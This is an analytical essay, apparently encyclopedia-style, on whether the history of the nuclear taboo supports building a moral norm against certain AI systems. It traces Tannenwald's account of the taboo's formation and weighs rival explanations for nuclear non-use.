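# The nuclear taboo as an argument for restraint in AI

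## Nuclear non-use since 1945 and the argument drawn from it for AI

The nuclear taboo is a claimed international norm against being the first to use nuclear weapons. Scholars proposed it to explain why no state has used such a weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the years before 2023, some scholars and campaigners took the taboo as a model for restraint in artificial intelligence. They reasoned that if moral revulsion had helped keep states from using their most powerful weapons, it might also keep them from using, or even building, certain AI systems. Asagiri (2026) drew the comparison again in November in *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint*, written for the news agency Inter Press Service.

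### The record of non-use

Few people expected nuclear weapons to stay unused for long. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody at the time seemed to find this exaggerated. The arsenals grew instead. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (2007) put the total in the 1980s at nearly 70,000 weapons and noted that military plans, alliances and national policies all contemplated using them. Nine states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea) now hold some 12,100 warheads, according to Wittner (2026) in *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners*.

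"Non-use" has a narrow meaning in this literature. Tannenwald counts a nuclear weapon as used only if it is dropped or launched outside a test. By that definition, a state that threatens its neighbour with nuclear attack or promises an ally nuclear protection has not used the bomb, even though it benefits from owning nuclear weapons.

Scholars are most interested in wars between a state with nuclear weapons and an opponent without them. China attacked American forces in the Korean War before it had nuclear weapons. In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs but used no nuclear weapons, and lost. The Soviet Union also accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired on American forces and on Israel in 1991. *This taboo is an asset to be treasured*,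 a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes Schelling's count, as of 2008, of five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. It is puzzling both that the nuclear-armed side held back when its enemy could not have replied in kind and that the other side was willing to fight at all.

In the latest case, the United States went to war with Iran twice in roughly a year, and its nuclear arsenal did not compel Tehran to give in (Inkstick, *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate*, 2026). In October 2026 President Trump ruled out a nuclear strike in that war, explaining, "We don't have to" (Reuters, carried in Al-Monitor, *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). Weeks later the commentator Tucker Carlson asserted, without evidence, that such a strike might be days away. Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could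 look like*, reported that any nuclear strike remained very unlikely, and by early December none had occurred.

Trump's remark that he saw no need for a nuclear weapon against Iran shows how hard the record is to interpret. Iran has no bomb, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain his restraint. But he did not say that using the weapon would be wrong. A moral prohibition, a lack of suitable targets, or some mixture of the two would lead to the same restraint.

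### Norms, taboos, stigma and deterrence

A *norm* is a shared standard of what actors of a given kind ought to do. Governments ought not to jail one another's ambassadors, for instance, and a government that does so knows that others will consider it in the wrong. Tannenwald applies the distinction between a norm and a habit to nuclear weapons, using "taboo" to mean the belief about non-use rather than non-use itself. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack could in principle come about with no norm at all.

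A *taboo* is an especially strong norm, under which people regard an act as unthinkable and not just unwise. Cannibalism is an example, since a hungry person does not weigh it against other meals. Schelling described Soviet conduct in Afghanistan in these terms. He said nuclear use there would have met with almost universal condemnation, but his stronger claim was that nobody would even have thought of it. A general who considers a nuclear strike and rejects it because of the diplomatic damage may be respecting a norm or may just be prudent, but a full taboo would have kept the general from considering it at all.

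*Stigma* is moral disgrace attached to a weapon or technology and to those who use it. Poison gas carries a stigma, and Schelling remarked that soldiers have traditionally despised poison. Three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, MacDonald (2022) wrote in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* that stigma might bring a state that broke the nuclear taboo condemnation from other leaders or censure at the United Nations, possibly alongside sanctions or military action. Nobody knows how severe the penalty would be, because no state has yet incurred it.

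*Deterrence* is restraint produced by fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason not to launch first, because the other would have retaliated with its surviving missiles. Deterrence could work even if no one on either side thought a launch immoral. Schelling distinguished it from an inhibition against using nuclear weapons, and the wars he offered as evidence of that inhibition all involved a possible target without the bomb.

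The AI argument relies heavily on the distinction between a *use norm*, which is against using a technology, and a *building norm*, which is against developing it at all. The nuclear taboo is a use norm, so a state can respect it fully while owning thousands of warheads. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, also writes a building norm into law, because it forbids developing, producing and possessing the weapons as well as using them. It has 75 member states and a further 26 signatories, according to the UN report reposted in nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). When MacDonald wrote in 2022, no state with nuclear weapons had signed it. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a partial building norm. It recognises five nuclear weapon states, commits them to negotiate towards disarmament, and binds its other members not to acquire nuclear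 weapons. Schelling valued these limits on production but thought the world might depend even more on shared inhibitions about use.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from the nuclear taboo to restraint in AI has five premises:

1. A moral norm, and not only fear or a lack of military value, helped to keep nuclear weapons unused.
2. Identifiable people and processes made that norm.
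3. The same processes can work on some AI systems.
4. Such a norm can cover building as well as use.
5. It can form in time, without a founding catastrophe.

If all five hold, people who want restraint in AI have good reason to build a moral stigma against certain systems, in addition to any work on treaties and technical safeguards.

The first premise allows that deterrence and luck may also have contributed to non-use. Tannenwald's article *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) called deterrence a wrong or incomplete explanation, and the later book of the same name explicitly does not claim that the taboo explains non-use alone, or even most of it. Tannenwald claims that the taboo was a necessary element, which is still a strong claim about eight decades of decisions made largely in secret.

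The second premise, if true, would make the history some guidance for building a similar norm. MacDonald, following Tannenwald, credits the nuclear taboo to grassroots antinuclear movements, states without nuclear weapons, the United Nations and the eventual stalemate between the superpowers. Campaigners can try to reproduce the first three but can do little about the fourth. If the norm owes most to luck, or to the number of years that passed without nuclear use, then nobody knows how to create another. Schelling left the explanation open, listing inevitability, careful design and luck as possibilities that deserved study.

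How much the fourth premise matters depends on which AI systems a campaigner has in mind. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. A norm against using such weapons would achieve most of what their opponents want, even if some armies kept prototypes. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Those who fear it mostly fear losing control of the system itself, which could happen without any leader ordering an attack. A norm that restricted its use but not its development would therefore be almost worthless to them.

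The argument includes the fifth premise because the nuclear taboo drew on the experience of Hiroshima, whereas advocates of restraint in AI want a norm in place before any disaster. In the case of superintelligence, they doubt that anyone would be able to learn from the disaster afterwards.

The premises can fail separately. Someone who accepts the first three and rejects the fourth still has a case for a norm against using some AI weapons. Rejecting the first weakens the argument more because it removes the main example, although a campaigner could cite another stigmatised weapon instead, such as poison gas.

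### Nuclear lessons in research on AI governance

The taboo argument belongs to a larger body of work that looks to the nuclear age for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports that paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists of the works selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued that existing agreements or law should expand to cover particular applications, such as AI-enabled weapons. The last exclusion matters for the taboo argument because opponents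 of autonomous weapons have made their case largely within an existing UN convention, so the 43 works are a poor sample of their writing.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. One, the early development of powerful technologies, includes Katja Grace's 2015 study of the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed and had at best limited success. Another is international security, where Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the prospect of attacks on their AI infrastructure deters rivals from a bid for dominance through superintelligence. A third is international institutions and agreements, where researchers consider whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. Most stress that software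 is much harder to inspect than uranium, and several propose controlling advanced chips instead. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where researchers borrow ideas from nuclear power, such as the rule that an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

None of the four focuses on moral prohibition. Hatz's account includes norms as a fallback where formal verification looks impossible, and as one component of a proposal modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the researchers in the review mostly borrowed the institutions and strategic theory of the nuclear age. Mentions of Hiroshima tend to count against the analogy, since several of the works observe that AI has nothing like the international agreement about danger that followed the bombing.

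Hatz's main conclusion is that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, and the review describes three ways this can happen. First, nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help analysts say exactly how two situations differ. Second, it provides warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan for AI that locked in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. Third, nuclear history makes radical ideas easier to discuss. Governments in the 1940s seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, so a similar proposal for AI has a precedent.

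This is a fair defence of much of the literature, but it covers only part of the taboo argument. If the taboo is used only to widen the range of options, bombs and software need not be closely alike. It is enough that states once came to regard a militarily useful weapon as untouchable. But the third premise is a prediction that processes which worked on one technology will work on another, and this requires the two to be alike at least in the features that made the processes work the first time. Among the studies reviewed, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also caution that the nuclear age is a single case, and Toby Ord cautions that history does not show directly what would have happened otherwise.

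### Whether the analogy misleads

Critics of nuclear analogies usually start with the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz lists the common ones: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy; AI systems are digital and hard to detect; private companies play a large part in developing them; and experts disagree about the risks.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more worried about the nuclear analogy's effect on policy. Gibbons thinks it has prevailed over dozens of other comparisons and is misdirecting American AI policy. A congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the United States race for advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project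 2". This should trouble advocates of a taboo, who cite nuclear history for its decades of restraint, because officials can use the same history to justify racing, and some evidently have.

Gibbons also compares who makes the decisions. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of leading AI companies likewise make momentous choices as individuals, and Gibbons finds the analogy helpful to the extent that it draws attention to this concentration of power. However, a nuclear launch kills directly, while a released AI model does harm later, when some of its many users use it maliciously. This difference poses a difficulty for the third premise, because the nuclear taboo attaches to a single act by a known person, and releasing a model to the public has no obvious nuclear counterpart.

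*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, makes a related complaint. It calls the equation of AI with the sudden effects of nuclear attack "misleadingly simple" and warns against reviving the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. This warning is in tension with the case for a taboo, because a taboo is itself all-or-nothing. Schelling saw that as a strength because the nuclear taboo covered even weapons smaller than the largest conventional bombs, and people who wanted exceptions for them got nowhere. All-or-nothing thinking may well have opposite effects when applied to threats and to prohibitions, so the complaint does not defeat the argument for a taboo. It does mean that campaigners who use nuclear imagery to make AI frightening cannot count on it to produce restraint as well.

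The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to the comfort that such analogies bring. People who are uncertain turn to history and find a story that ends well, such as the version of the nuclear arms race in which it "was managed". The objection applies most strongly to non-use, which is the most reassuring part of the nuclear past and the part on which the taboo argument is based. If a nuclear war had broken out in 1962, nobody would now recommend the nuclear taboo as a model. Schelling, who believed in the taboo and wanted governments to protect it, opened his Nobel lecture by calling sixty years without nuclear use a stunning achievement "or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune".

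## How the nuclear taboo formed

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist then at Brown University, has made the fullest case that the non-use of nuclear weapons was an achievement and not only luck. In her 1999 article, she examined how the taboo restrained American leaders and deliberately set aside its origins. She traced those origins in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) and combined the two accounts in her 2007 book. This history is the main support for the AI argument's second premise, that identifiable people and processes made the norm. Anyone hoping to create another such norm would want to know which of those processes actually produced the taboo.

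### What the taboo forbids and what it permits

Tannenwald takes her idea of a taboo from anthropology, where it means a prohibition, usually on doing, saying or touching something, that protects people from conduct they regard as dangerous. The prohibition on first use of nuclear weapons shares several features with such taboos. It concerns danger, people expect terrible or unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it, and it draws a bright line between use and non-use. But states may own nuclear weapons and rehearse using them, which Tannenwald contrasts with the Hindu taboo on eating beef.

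Tannenwald argues that the norm against using nuclear weapons is a taboo partly because people believe it is one. American leaders were using the word in the early 1950s, when non-use had hardly lasted long enough to count as a tradition. Their use of the word is limited evidence of a taboo, because a politician who calls something taboo may mean only that it is unpopular. In the 1999 article, Tannenwald grants that the early norm was not yet a full taboo and that it came to be taken for granted over time.

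The 1999 article ascribes three kinds of effect to the taboo. The plainest is regulative, which means the taboo forbids an act that states might otherwise commit. A second kind is constitutive, which means the taboo helps define what things are and who people are. It sorts weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds, and it has become part of what governments mean by a "civilized" state. When asked during the 1991 Gulf War about using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, White House chief of staff John Sununu reportedly replied, "we just don't do things like that." He was describing what sort of country the United States was, without mentioning the consequences of using the weapons.

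Tannenwald calls the remaining effects permissive, because when stigma centres on one weapon, others look acceptable by comparison. In the same war, the American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials had likened to that of a small nuclear weapon. Its attacks on Iraq's electricity and water systems led to many civilian deaths from disease and shortages of food, clean water and medical care. Officials explaining why they did not need nuclear weapons tended to say that conventional forces could do equivalent damage without the moral drawback. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo had drawn attention away from these practices and even helped to legitimise them.

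That conclusion is an inference, because the coalition might have bombed Iraq in the same way if nobody had ever invented nuclear weapons. Still, stigmatising one of several technologies that do similar harm risks making the others look more acceptable. A taboo on weapons that choose their own targets, for example, could make a weapon that needs only a hurried click from a human operator look responsible by comparison.

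### Setting the bomb apart

The atomic bomb carried no special stigma in August 1945. Most American leaders regarded it as a continuation of the bombing that had already burned down much of urban Japan, and the public overwhelmingly approved. There were two precedents for how atomic weapons might be treated after the war. One was the bombing of cities, which the US Air Force followed when it planned to drop atomic bombs on cities in future wars. The other was poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second. The Franck report, written by a group of scientists from the bomb project in June 1945, suggested that public disapproval might likewise keep atomic weapons from being used.

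As reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, worked to play down the evidence. Tannenwald thinks they feared that people would class the bomb with poison gas.

In Tannenwald's account, stigmatising a weapon begins with putting it in a category of its own, and President Truman helped do this. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombing, telling the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He also refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. From 1946 the bombs belonged to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and only the president could order their use. Truman explained that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it was used to "wipe out women and children and unarmed people".

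These facts are well documented. William Burr reviewed Tannenwald's 2007 book in *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, published by the Arms Control Association. Burr directs the nuclear history project at the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group. He had commented on an early draft of the book, so he was not wholly detached, but he judged Tannenwald to be on firm ground about Truman's second thoughts. He also called Truman inconsistent, since the fire-bombing of Japanese cities had killed many civilians too. Truman later began an enormous nuclear build-up.

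The United Nations gave this separate category a name, *weapons of mass destruction*. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a UN Atomic Energy Commission, distinct from the American agency, to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the American government's wartime science chief, supplied that wording and later recalled that he had mainly had biological weapons in mind. In August 1948 another UN commission formally defined the category as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons of comparable destructive effect.

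It is harder to show that the category changed anyone's decision. Tannenwald describes Truman's policies as creating a mindset in which the taboo took root, and mindsets leave few records. The best evidence may be a remark that Burr quotes from the book. Near the end of the 1950s Neil McElroy, then secretary of defense, made the comparison with gas that Groves had tried to prevent. He acknowledged that world opinion could make nuclear weapons "unusable in war, as proved to be the case with chemical weapons".

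### The movement against the bomb

Public opposition was slow to develop. Pacifists, some church leaders and some atomic scientists protested in 1945, but most people stayed quiet. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima defied the American occupation authorities to hold the first rally openly demanding the bomb's abolition. The following year the World Peace Council, a communist-led body, launched the Stockholm appeal to ban nuclear weapons. Tannenwald puts the signatures at 500 million. That would have been about a fifth of everyone alive, so the total was probably due to communist organisation as well as individual conviction.

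A mass movement against nuclear weapons followed the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its best-known groups were the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States, and Pugwash, an international network of scientists. Members marched, bought newspaper advertisements, trespassed on weapons sites and sailed into test zones. Protests against fallout from tests drew the largest crowds. Strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, had turned up in milk products and animal bones.

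Tannenwald thinks the antinuclear movement's main achievement was to change how people thought of nuclear weapons. Fallout made the bomb seem less like a very large explosive and more like poison gas. The movement also argued against the bomb on moral grounds and insisted that nuclear policy concerned everyone, not only the governments that had bombs. Tannenwald said in a 2010 interview that there was little of the disarmament the movement wanted until the Cold War ended, but that the movement had made it impossible to think of the bomb as just another weapon.

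The mass movement against nuclear weapons began too late to have created the inhibition against using them. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, and in April the State Department wanted to "reduce the moral stigma". The movement began a year later, and American polls turned against first use at about the same time. More likely sources of the inhibition are the hostile European opinion that the State Department had been reporting since the Korean War, the objections of allied governments, the Stockholm appeal and the example set by Truman. The movement could have sustained the inhibition while the administration tried to destroy it, and the records support this smaller claim much better.

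### Moral pressure as a weapon

A *norm entrepreneur* is a person, group or state that works to create a norm. The Soviet Union was one of the most persistent norm entrepreneurs behind the nuclear taboo, even though it was building nuclear weapons of its own. Through the 1940s and 1950s it regularly proposed a ban on their use, as a first step towards comprehensive disarmament. A ban would have favoured it, because it had the larger conventional army and the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. China's leaders promoted the Stockholm appeal partly to discourage the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea.

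Tannenwald calls this normative power politics, in which a state tries to stigmatize the weapons that give its rival an advantage. American officials dismissed the proposals as propaganda and insisted that any ban come with verified disarmament. But they could not risk looking like the side that wanted nuclear war, so they kept attending disarmament talks. However cynically they took part, both superpowers helped sustain a discussion in which nuclear weapons were the problem.

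Poorer and weaker states continued the pressure. Countries outside the two Cold War blocs won a majority in the UN General Assembly, and from 1961 they passed resolutions that called for a ban on using nuclear weapons and equated their use with crimes against humanity. There is fairly good evidence that this pressure mattered, because internal American documents record officials saying they had to "show progress" on arms control. Some argued for promising not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none, partly to hold off demands for a general pledge against first use.

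A sceptic could say that the taboo was therefore a by-product of superpower rivalry. Tannenwald replies that Soviet propaganda worked because it coincided with what Western activists and developing countries were already saying, and that American leaders could have dismissed it more easily without those other voices. That is plausible, but we can't test whether the taboo would have formed without the Soviet Union. This uncertainty matters for AI because campaigners can found organisations and lobby the UN, but they can't control whether a major power also stands to gain from stigmatising its rival's technology.

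### American resistance and why it failed

The Eisenhower administration spent years trying to make nuclear weapons ordinary. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them as "available for use as other munitions". In December 1954 NATO formally accepted that it might use tactical nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack. Dulles criticized in speeches what he considered a false distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, and in 1957 he wrote that newer bombs need not cause vast destruction. The government also kept peace groups under surveillance, tried to derail Pugwash meetings, held back information about radiation, and spread pro-nuclear material, some of it knowingly false.

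The campaign failed, and its leaders admitted it. Dulles told the National Security Council in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready to accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look as ruthless as Germany had. In August 1958 Eisenhower remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but that world opinion was more powerful in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing that year and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, the first time states had banned the testing of a weapon.

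The best evidence in this account that the taboo constrained leaders is that Eisenhower and Dulles, who did not share it, repeatedly described it in private as a limit on what they could do. They had no motive to exaggerate it there.

The nuclear taboo grew even though it concerned the strongest state's most important weapon and that state opposed it. Realists, who explain international politics by power and material interest, would not have predicted this, because they expect norms to follow the wishes of the strongest states. If the taboo did form this way, campaigners for restraint in AI can start before the leading AI power agrees with them.

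The American case offers only limited lessons for AI, though. The United States was a democracy that led an alliance, so its leaders had to care what voters and allied governments thought. Tannenwald concedes that this may make it an easier case for the influence of norms. A closed government might have felt much less pressure. The US government had also helped to create the taboo it was resisting, through Truman's rules on custody and Vannevar Bush's phrase about mass destruction.

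The taboo became secure only after American policy changed. The Kennedy administration wanted to rely less on nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 convinced both superpowers that a nuclear war between them would be a disaster. The United States then accepted limits it had previously refused. It supported a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America in 1967, signed the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences, and promised in 1978 not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then, Tannenwald writes, superpower self-interest was a primary force behind the taboo. The norm had emerged despite American opposition, but it probably lasted in large part because it came to serve American interests. The nuclear powers never wanted or accepted a formal ban on use.

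### Conviction and habit

Some leaders came to believe that using the bomb would be wrong. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defense and state under Kennedy and Johnson, both objected to nuclear weapons on moral as well as military grounds. Rusk wrote that Americans who used them would have "worn the mark of Cain for generations to come". Acting on these views, the two men blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and had electronic locks fitted to prevent unauthorised launches.

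The actions are on record, but much of the evidence for the motives comes from memoirs and interviews given decades later, when having opposed nuclear use would not have hurt a former official's reputation. McNamara insisted at a 1997 conference that world opinion had played no part in keeping nuclear weapons out of Vietnam, but Tannenwald calls this implausible. Burr thinks her book could have made more of the personal convictions of Ronald Reagan, whose associates remembered him calling nuclear weapons "inherently evil".

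If individual conscience mattered this much, chance did too. Tannenwald concedes that the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, had Eisenhower been president before Truman. This part of the taboo's formation is therefore easy to identify but almost impossible to repeat, because no campaign can arrange for the first person to use a weapon to be horrified by it and then remain in charge of it for seven more years.

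Each time leaders held back from using nuclear weapons, for whatever reason, they added to a pattern that people gradually came to treat as an obligation. Tannenwald compares this to custom in international law. The reason did not have to be moral. Leaders might hold back because they had too few bombs, or because the enemy agreed to terms in time, as China did in Korea in 1953. After that war, a new group of American military chiefs seem to have understood this process and wanted to stop it. They worried about the precedent and wanted a clear decision on whether they could use nuclear weapons in the next war.

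A habit of this kind needs a clear boundary, and officials and activists defended the boundary even where crossing it might have done little harm. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation. The government abandoned the idea in 1974, partly because of cost and contamination, but also, Schelling argued, because even harmless nuclear explosions would get the world used to them. In 1977 and 1978 protesters opposed the neutron bomb, which produced less blast and more radiation than other warheads. It was hardly more inhumane than the weapons already in the arsenal, but critics feared that it would make nuclear war look more feasible. President Carter did not put it into production.

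These episodes suggest that the taboo no longer depended on the harm that first justified it. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, distinguish a taboo on nuclear weapons as such from the older rule that armies must not target civilians. Both used to rule out nuclear strikes, but accurate low-yield weapons are changing that. They cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older warheads and perhaps as few as 700 with precise ones. Someone who objects only to killing civilians might accept the second strike, but the taboo would still forbid it.

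### The slow spread of the bomb

Tannenwald adds that nuclear weapons spread slowly, which had little to do with persuasion but gave the taboo time to develop. At first the weapons were hard to make, and later policies and norms held back their spread. The 2005 article spends only a sentence on the point, but the chronology supports it. During the 1950s, when the norm was weakest and the US government was working against it, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb. If a dozen governments had owned one, several of them fighting wars, any one of them could have ended the restraint by using it. Norms are also generally easier to enforce in a small group.

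The later part of the condition is partly circular, because the stigma on nuclear weapons helped persuade states not to acquire them. The earlier part rests on the difficulty of enriching uranium, which did not depend on the stigma. A norm about AI would need a comparable source of delay, and moral argument cannot provide one while the norm is still weak. Controls on advanced chips, which several of the researchers in Hatz's review propose, are the nearest candidate.

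### Where the account is open to dispute

Burr found the overall case for a taboo persuasive, despite some factual errors, such as a wrong date for the first test of a deliverable hydrogen bomb. His main objection concerns motive. On Korea, he thinks Tannenwald plays down the fear of a wider war, which worried Dean Acheson, the secretary of state whose opinion counted most with Truman. He finds too little evidence on civilian leaders in the Gulf War to show whether they had absorbed the taboo or were simply being practical. The same doubt applies to how the taboo formed, because restraint adds to the pattern of non-use whether leaders act from prudence or conscience. The norm's moral content is therefore harder to prove, although its rise is easier to explain.

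The evidence is also mostly American. Tannenwald says that a full account would have to examine how other countries came to accept the taboo, and little of that work existed in 2005. The historian Avner Cohen had found a "double sense of prohibition" among Israeli leaders, who felt bound by both the global norm and their country's own moral code. Soviet leaders' reasons for not using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan are obscure. India and Pakistan looked less reassuring, because they repeatedly exchanged nuclear threats after their 1998 tests. Pervez Hoodbhoy and Zia Mian, whom Tannenwald cites, blamed the lack of an informed and organised public able to restrain the two countries' leaders. That fits the theory that organised opinion helped to produce restraint elsewhere, but it counts against the idea that the taboo, once formed, spreads by itself.

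A newer criticism is that accounts of this kind treat norms as too settled. Goddard and Larkin direct it mainly at recent survey research, and they credit earlier work on the taboo with recognising that people fought over it. They argue that people never stop contesting norms, and that they choose among competing ones to justify what they want, sometimes sincerely and sometimes not. In the 1949 dispute known as the Revolt of the Admirals, the US Navy and Air Force competed for support in Congress for their rival nuclear strategies, and both made moral arguments about protecting civilians and the right to retaliate in self-defence. Tannenwald's 2005 history leaves out this dispute, although it took place within the American military when the bomb's status was most uncertain.

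Tannenwald does not regard the taboo as permanent either. VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, summarised a talk of hers in *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons*. She warned that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the public discussion of scenarios that followed, risked making nuclear use seem normal. She took some encouragement from the UN secretary-general and others, who had responded by calling nuclear use unacceptable.

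## Rival explanations of why nuclear weapons have not been used

Even if activists, diplomats and presidents built a nuclear taboo, leaders may have left the weapons unused for other reasons. The AI argument's first premise, that a moral norm helped to prevent nuclear use, therefore has to be weighed against several other explanations of why no one has used the weapons in eighty-one years.

### What each explanation predicts

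The most familiar explanation is fear of retaliation. If it is right, states hold back against opponents who can retaliate with nuclear weapons, or whose allies can, but have no special reason to hold back against anyone else. *When the World's at Stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that throughout the Cold War leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike, because a nuclear reply would plainly follow.

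Goddard and Larkin point out that this explanation combines two ideas, the damage retaliation would do and the credibility of the threat. If the damage is what restrains leaders, even a small chance of retaliation is enough. If credibility is what matters, leaders are restrained only when they believe retaliation will come, and nuclear use becomes more likely whenever a threat looks like a bluff. President Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" threatened aggressors with a major nuclear attack. The damage would have been enormous, but critics doubted the threat because carrying it out could mean national suicide. Strategists then developed smaller and more flexible options that a president might actually order.

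Leaders may also have seen little military use for nuclear weapons. A commander might have few bombs, no target worth one, or a conventional weapon that would do the same job. Unlike fear of retaliation, this explanation covers wars against opponents without the bomb. It predicts that a leader with plenty of bombs and a suitable target will use them, and that leaders' private discussions will be about targets and casualties rather than right and wrong.

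In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2009) attributes non-use mainly to concern for reputation. He argues that nuclear states deterred themselves because the weapons' horrific effects would make any user look bad, signal hostile intentions and risk setting a precedent for others. Over time, leaders refrained partly because earlier leaders had, and the habit became an informal norm. In Paul's account, moral and legal considerations matter insofar as they affect reputation. The tradition also suited the superpowers, because it lent legitimacy to their near-monopoly and helped discourage other states from wanting the bomb.

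Tannenwald's taboo can restrain a leader in two ways. Leaders who share it think nuclear use is wrong, or never consider it. Leaders who do not share it may still hold back because they fear other people's revulsion, which Tannenwald calls the taboo's instrumental form. This form is very hard to distinguish from Paul's tradition, since in both cases a leader worries about what others will think. The two scholars disagree more clearly about how firm the restraint is. In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), Paul argues that people do not discuss breaking a real taboo, whereas nuclear states write plans for using their weapons. He expects the tradition to give way under enough pressure.

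Finally, the world may have been lucky. Luck mainly explains why accidents, false alarms and misjudgements did not end in a nuclear explosion, so it is compatible with any of the other explanations. If luck played a part, there should have been near misses in which the outcome depended on chance. The long record of non-use does little to rule luck out. If the risk of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the chance of eighty-one years without any would still have been about 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 8 per cent.

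### Why wars against non-nuclear opponents are more informative

In a crisis between two nuclear powers, either fear of retaliation or a taboo could explain why neither side fires, so these cases don't show which was responsible. A leader facing an opponent without the bomb has little retaliation to fear, but a taboo would still be a reason to hold back. Tannenwald chose to study the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf for this reason.

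Such wars still don't completely isolate the taboo. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, including the Soviet Union, which had tested a bomb in 1949. Low military value and concern for reputation would also lead to restraint against a weak opponent. To separate these explanations, Tannenwald looked at how officials argued in private. If only material considerations mattered, the records should contain only costs and benefits, such as escalation and the supply of bombs. If a taboo mattered, officials should also mention the prohibition itself. She also asked who had to justify their position. In 1945 the few officials who doubted that the bomb should be dropped on Japan had to do so, but by the 1960s anyone who wanted to discuss using it did.

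In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, Paul (1995) lists five cases of non-nuclear states attacking nuclear-armed ones, including the Egyptian and Syrian offensives against Israel in 1973. Tannenwald suggests that the attackers may have relied on the general revulsion against nuclear use. But they may instead have calculated that their opponent would lose more than it gained from a nuclear strike. This is closer to the view of the political scientist Paul Avey, whose book *Tempting Fate* is the subject of Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Tempting Fate*. Avey argues that leaders of non-nuclear states can examine an opponent's incentives and judge the likely gains and losses for themselves. The attacks are good evidence that these leaders expected restraint, but they don't show why the leaders expected it.

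### The Korean War

The Korean War offers some support for almost every explanation. In 1950 and 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, gave practical reasons for not using atomic bombs. The stockpile was small, and they wanted to keep it for Europe. They saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that if a bomb was used and failed to settle the battle, atomic weapons would no longer deter anyone.

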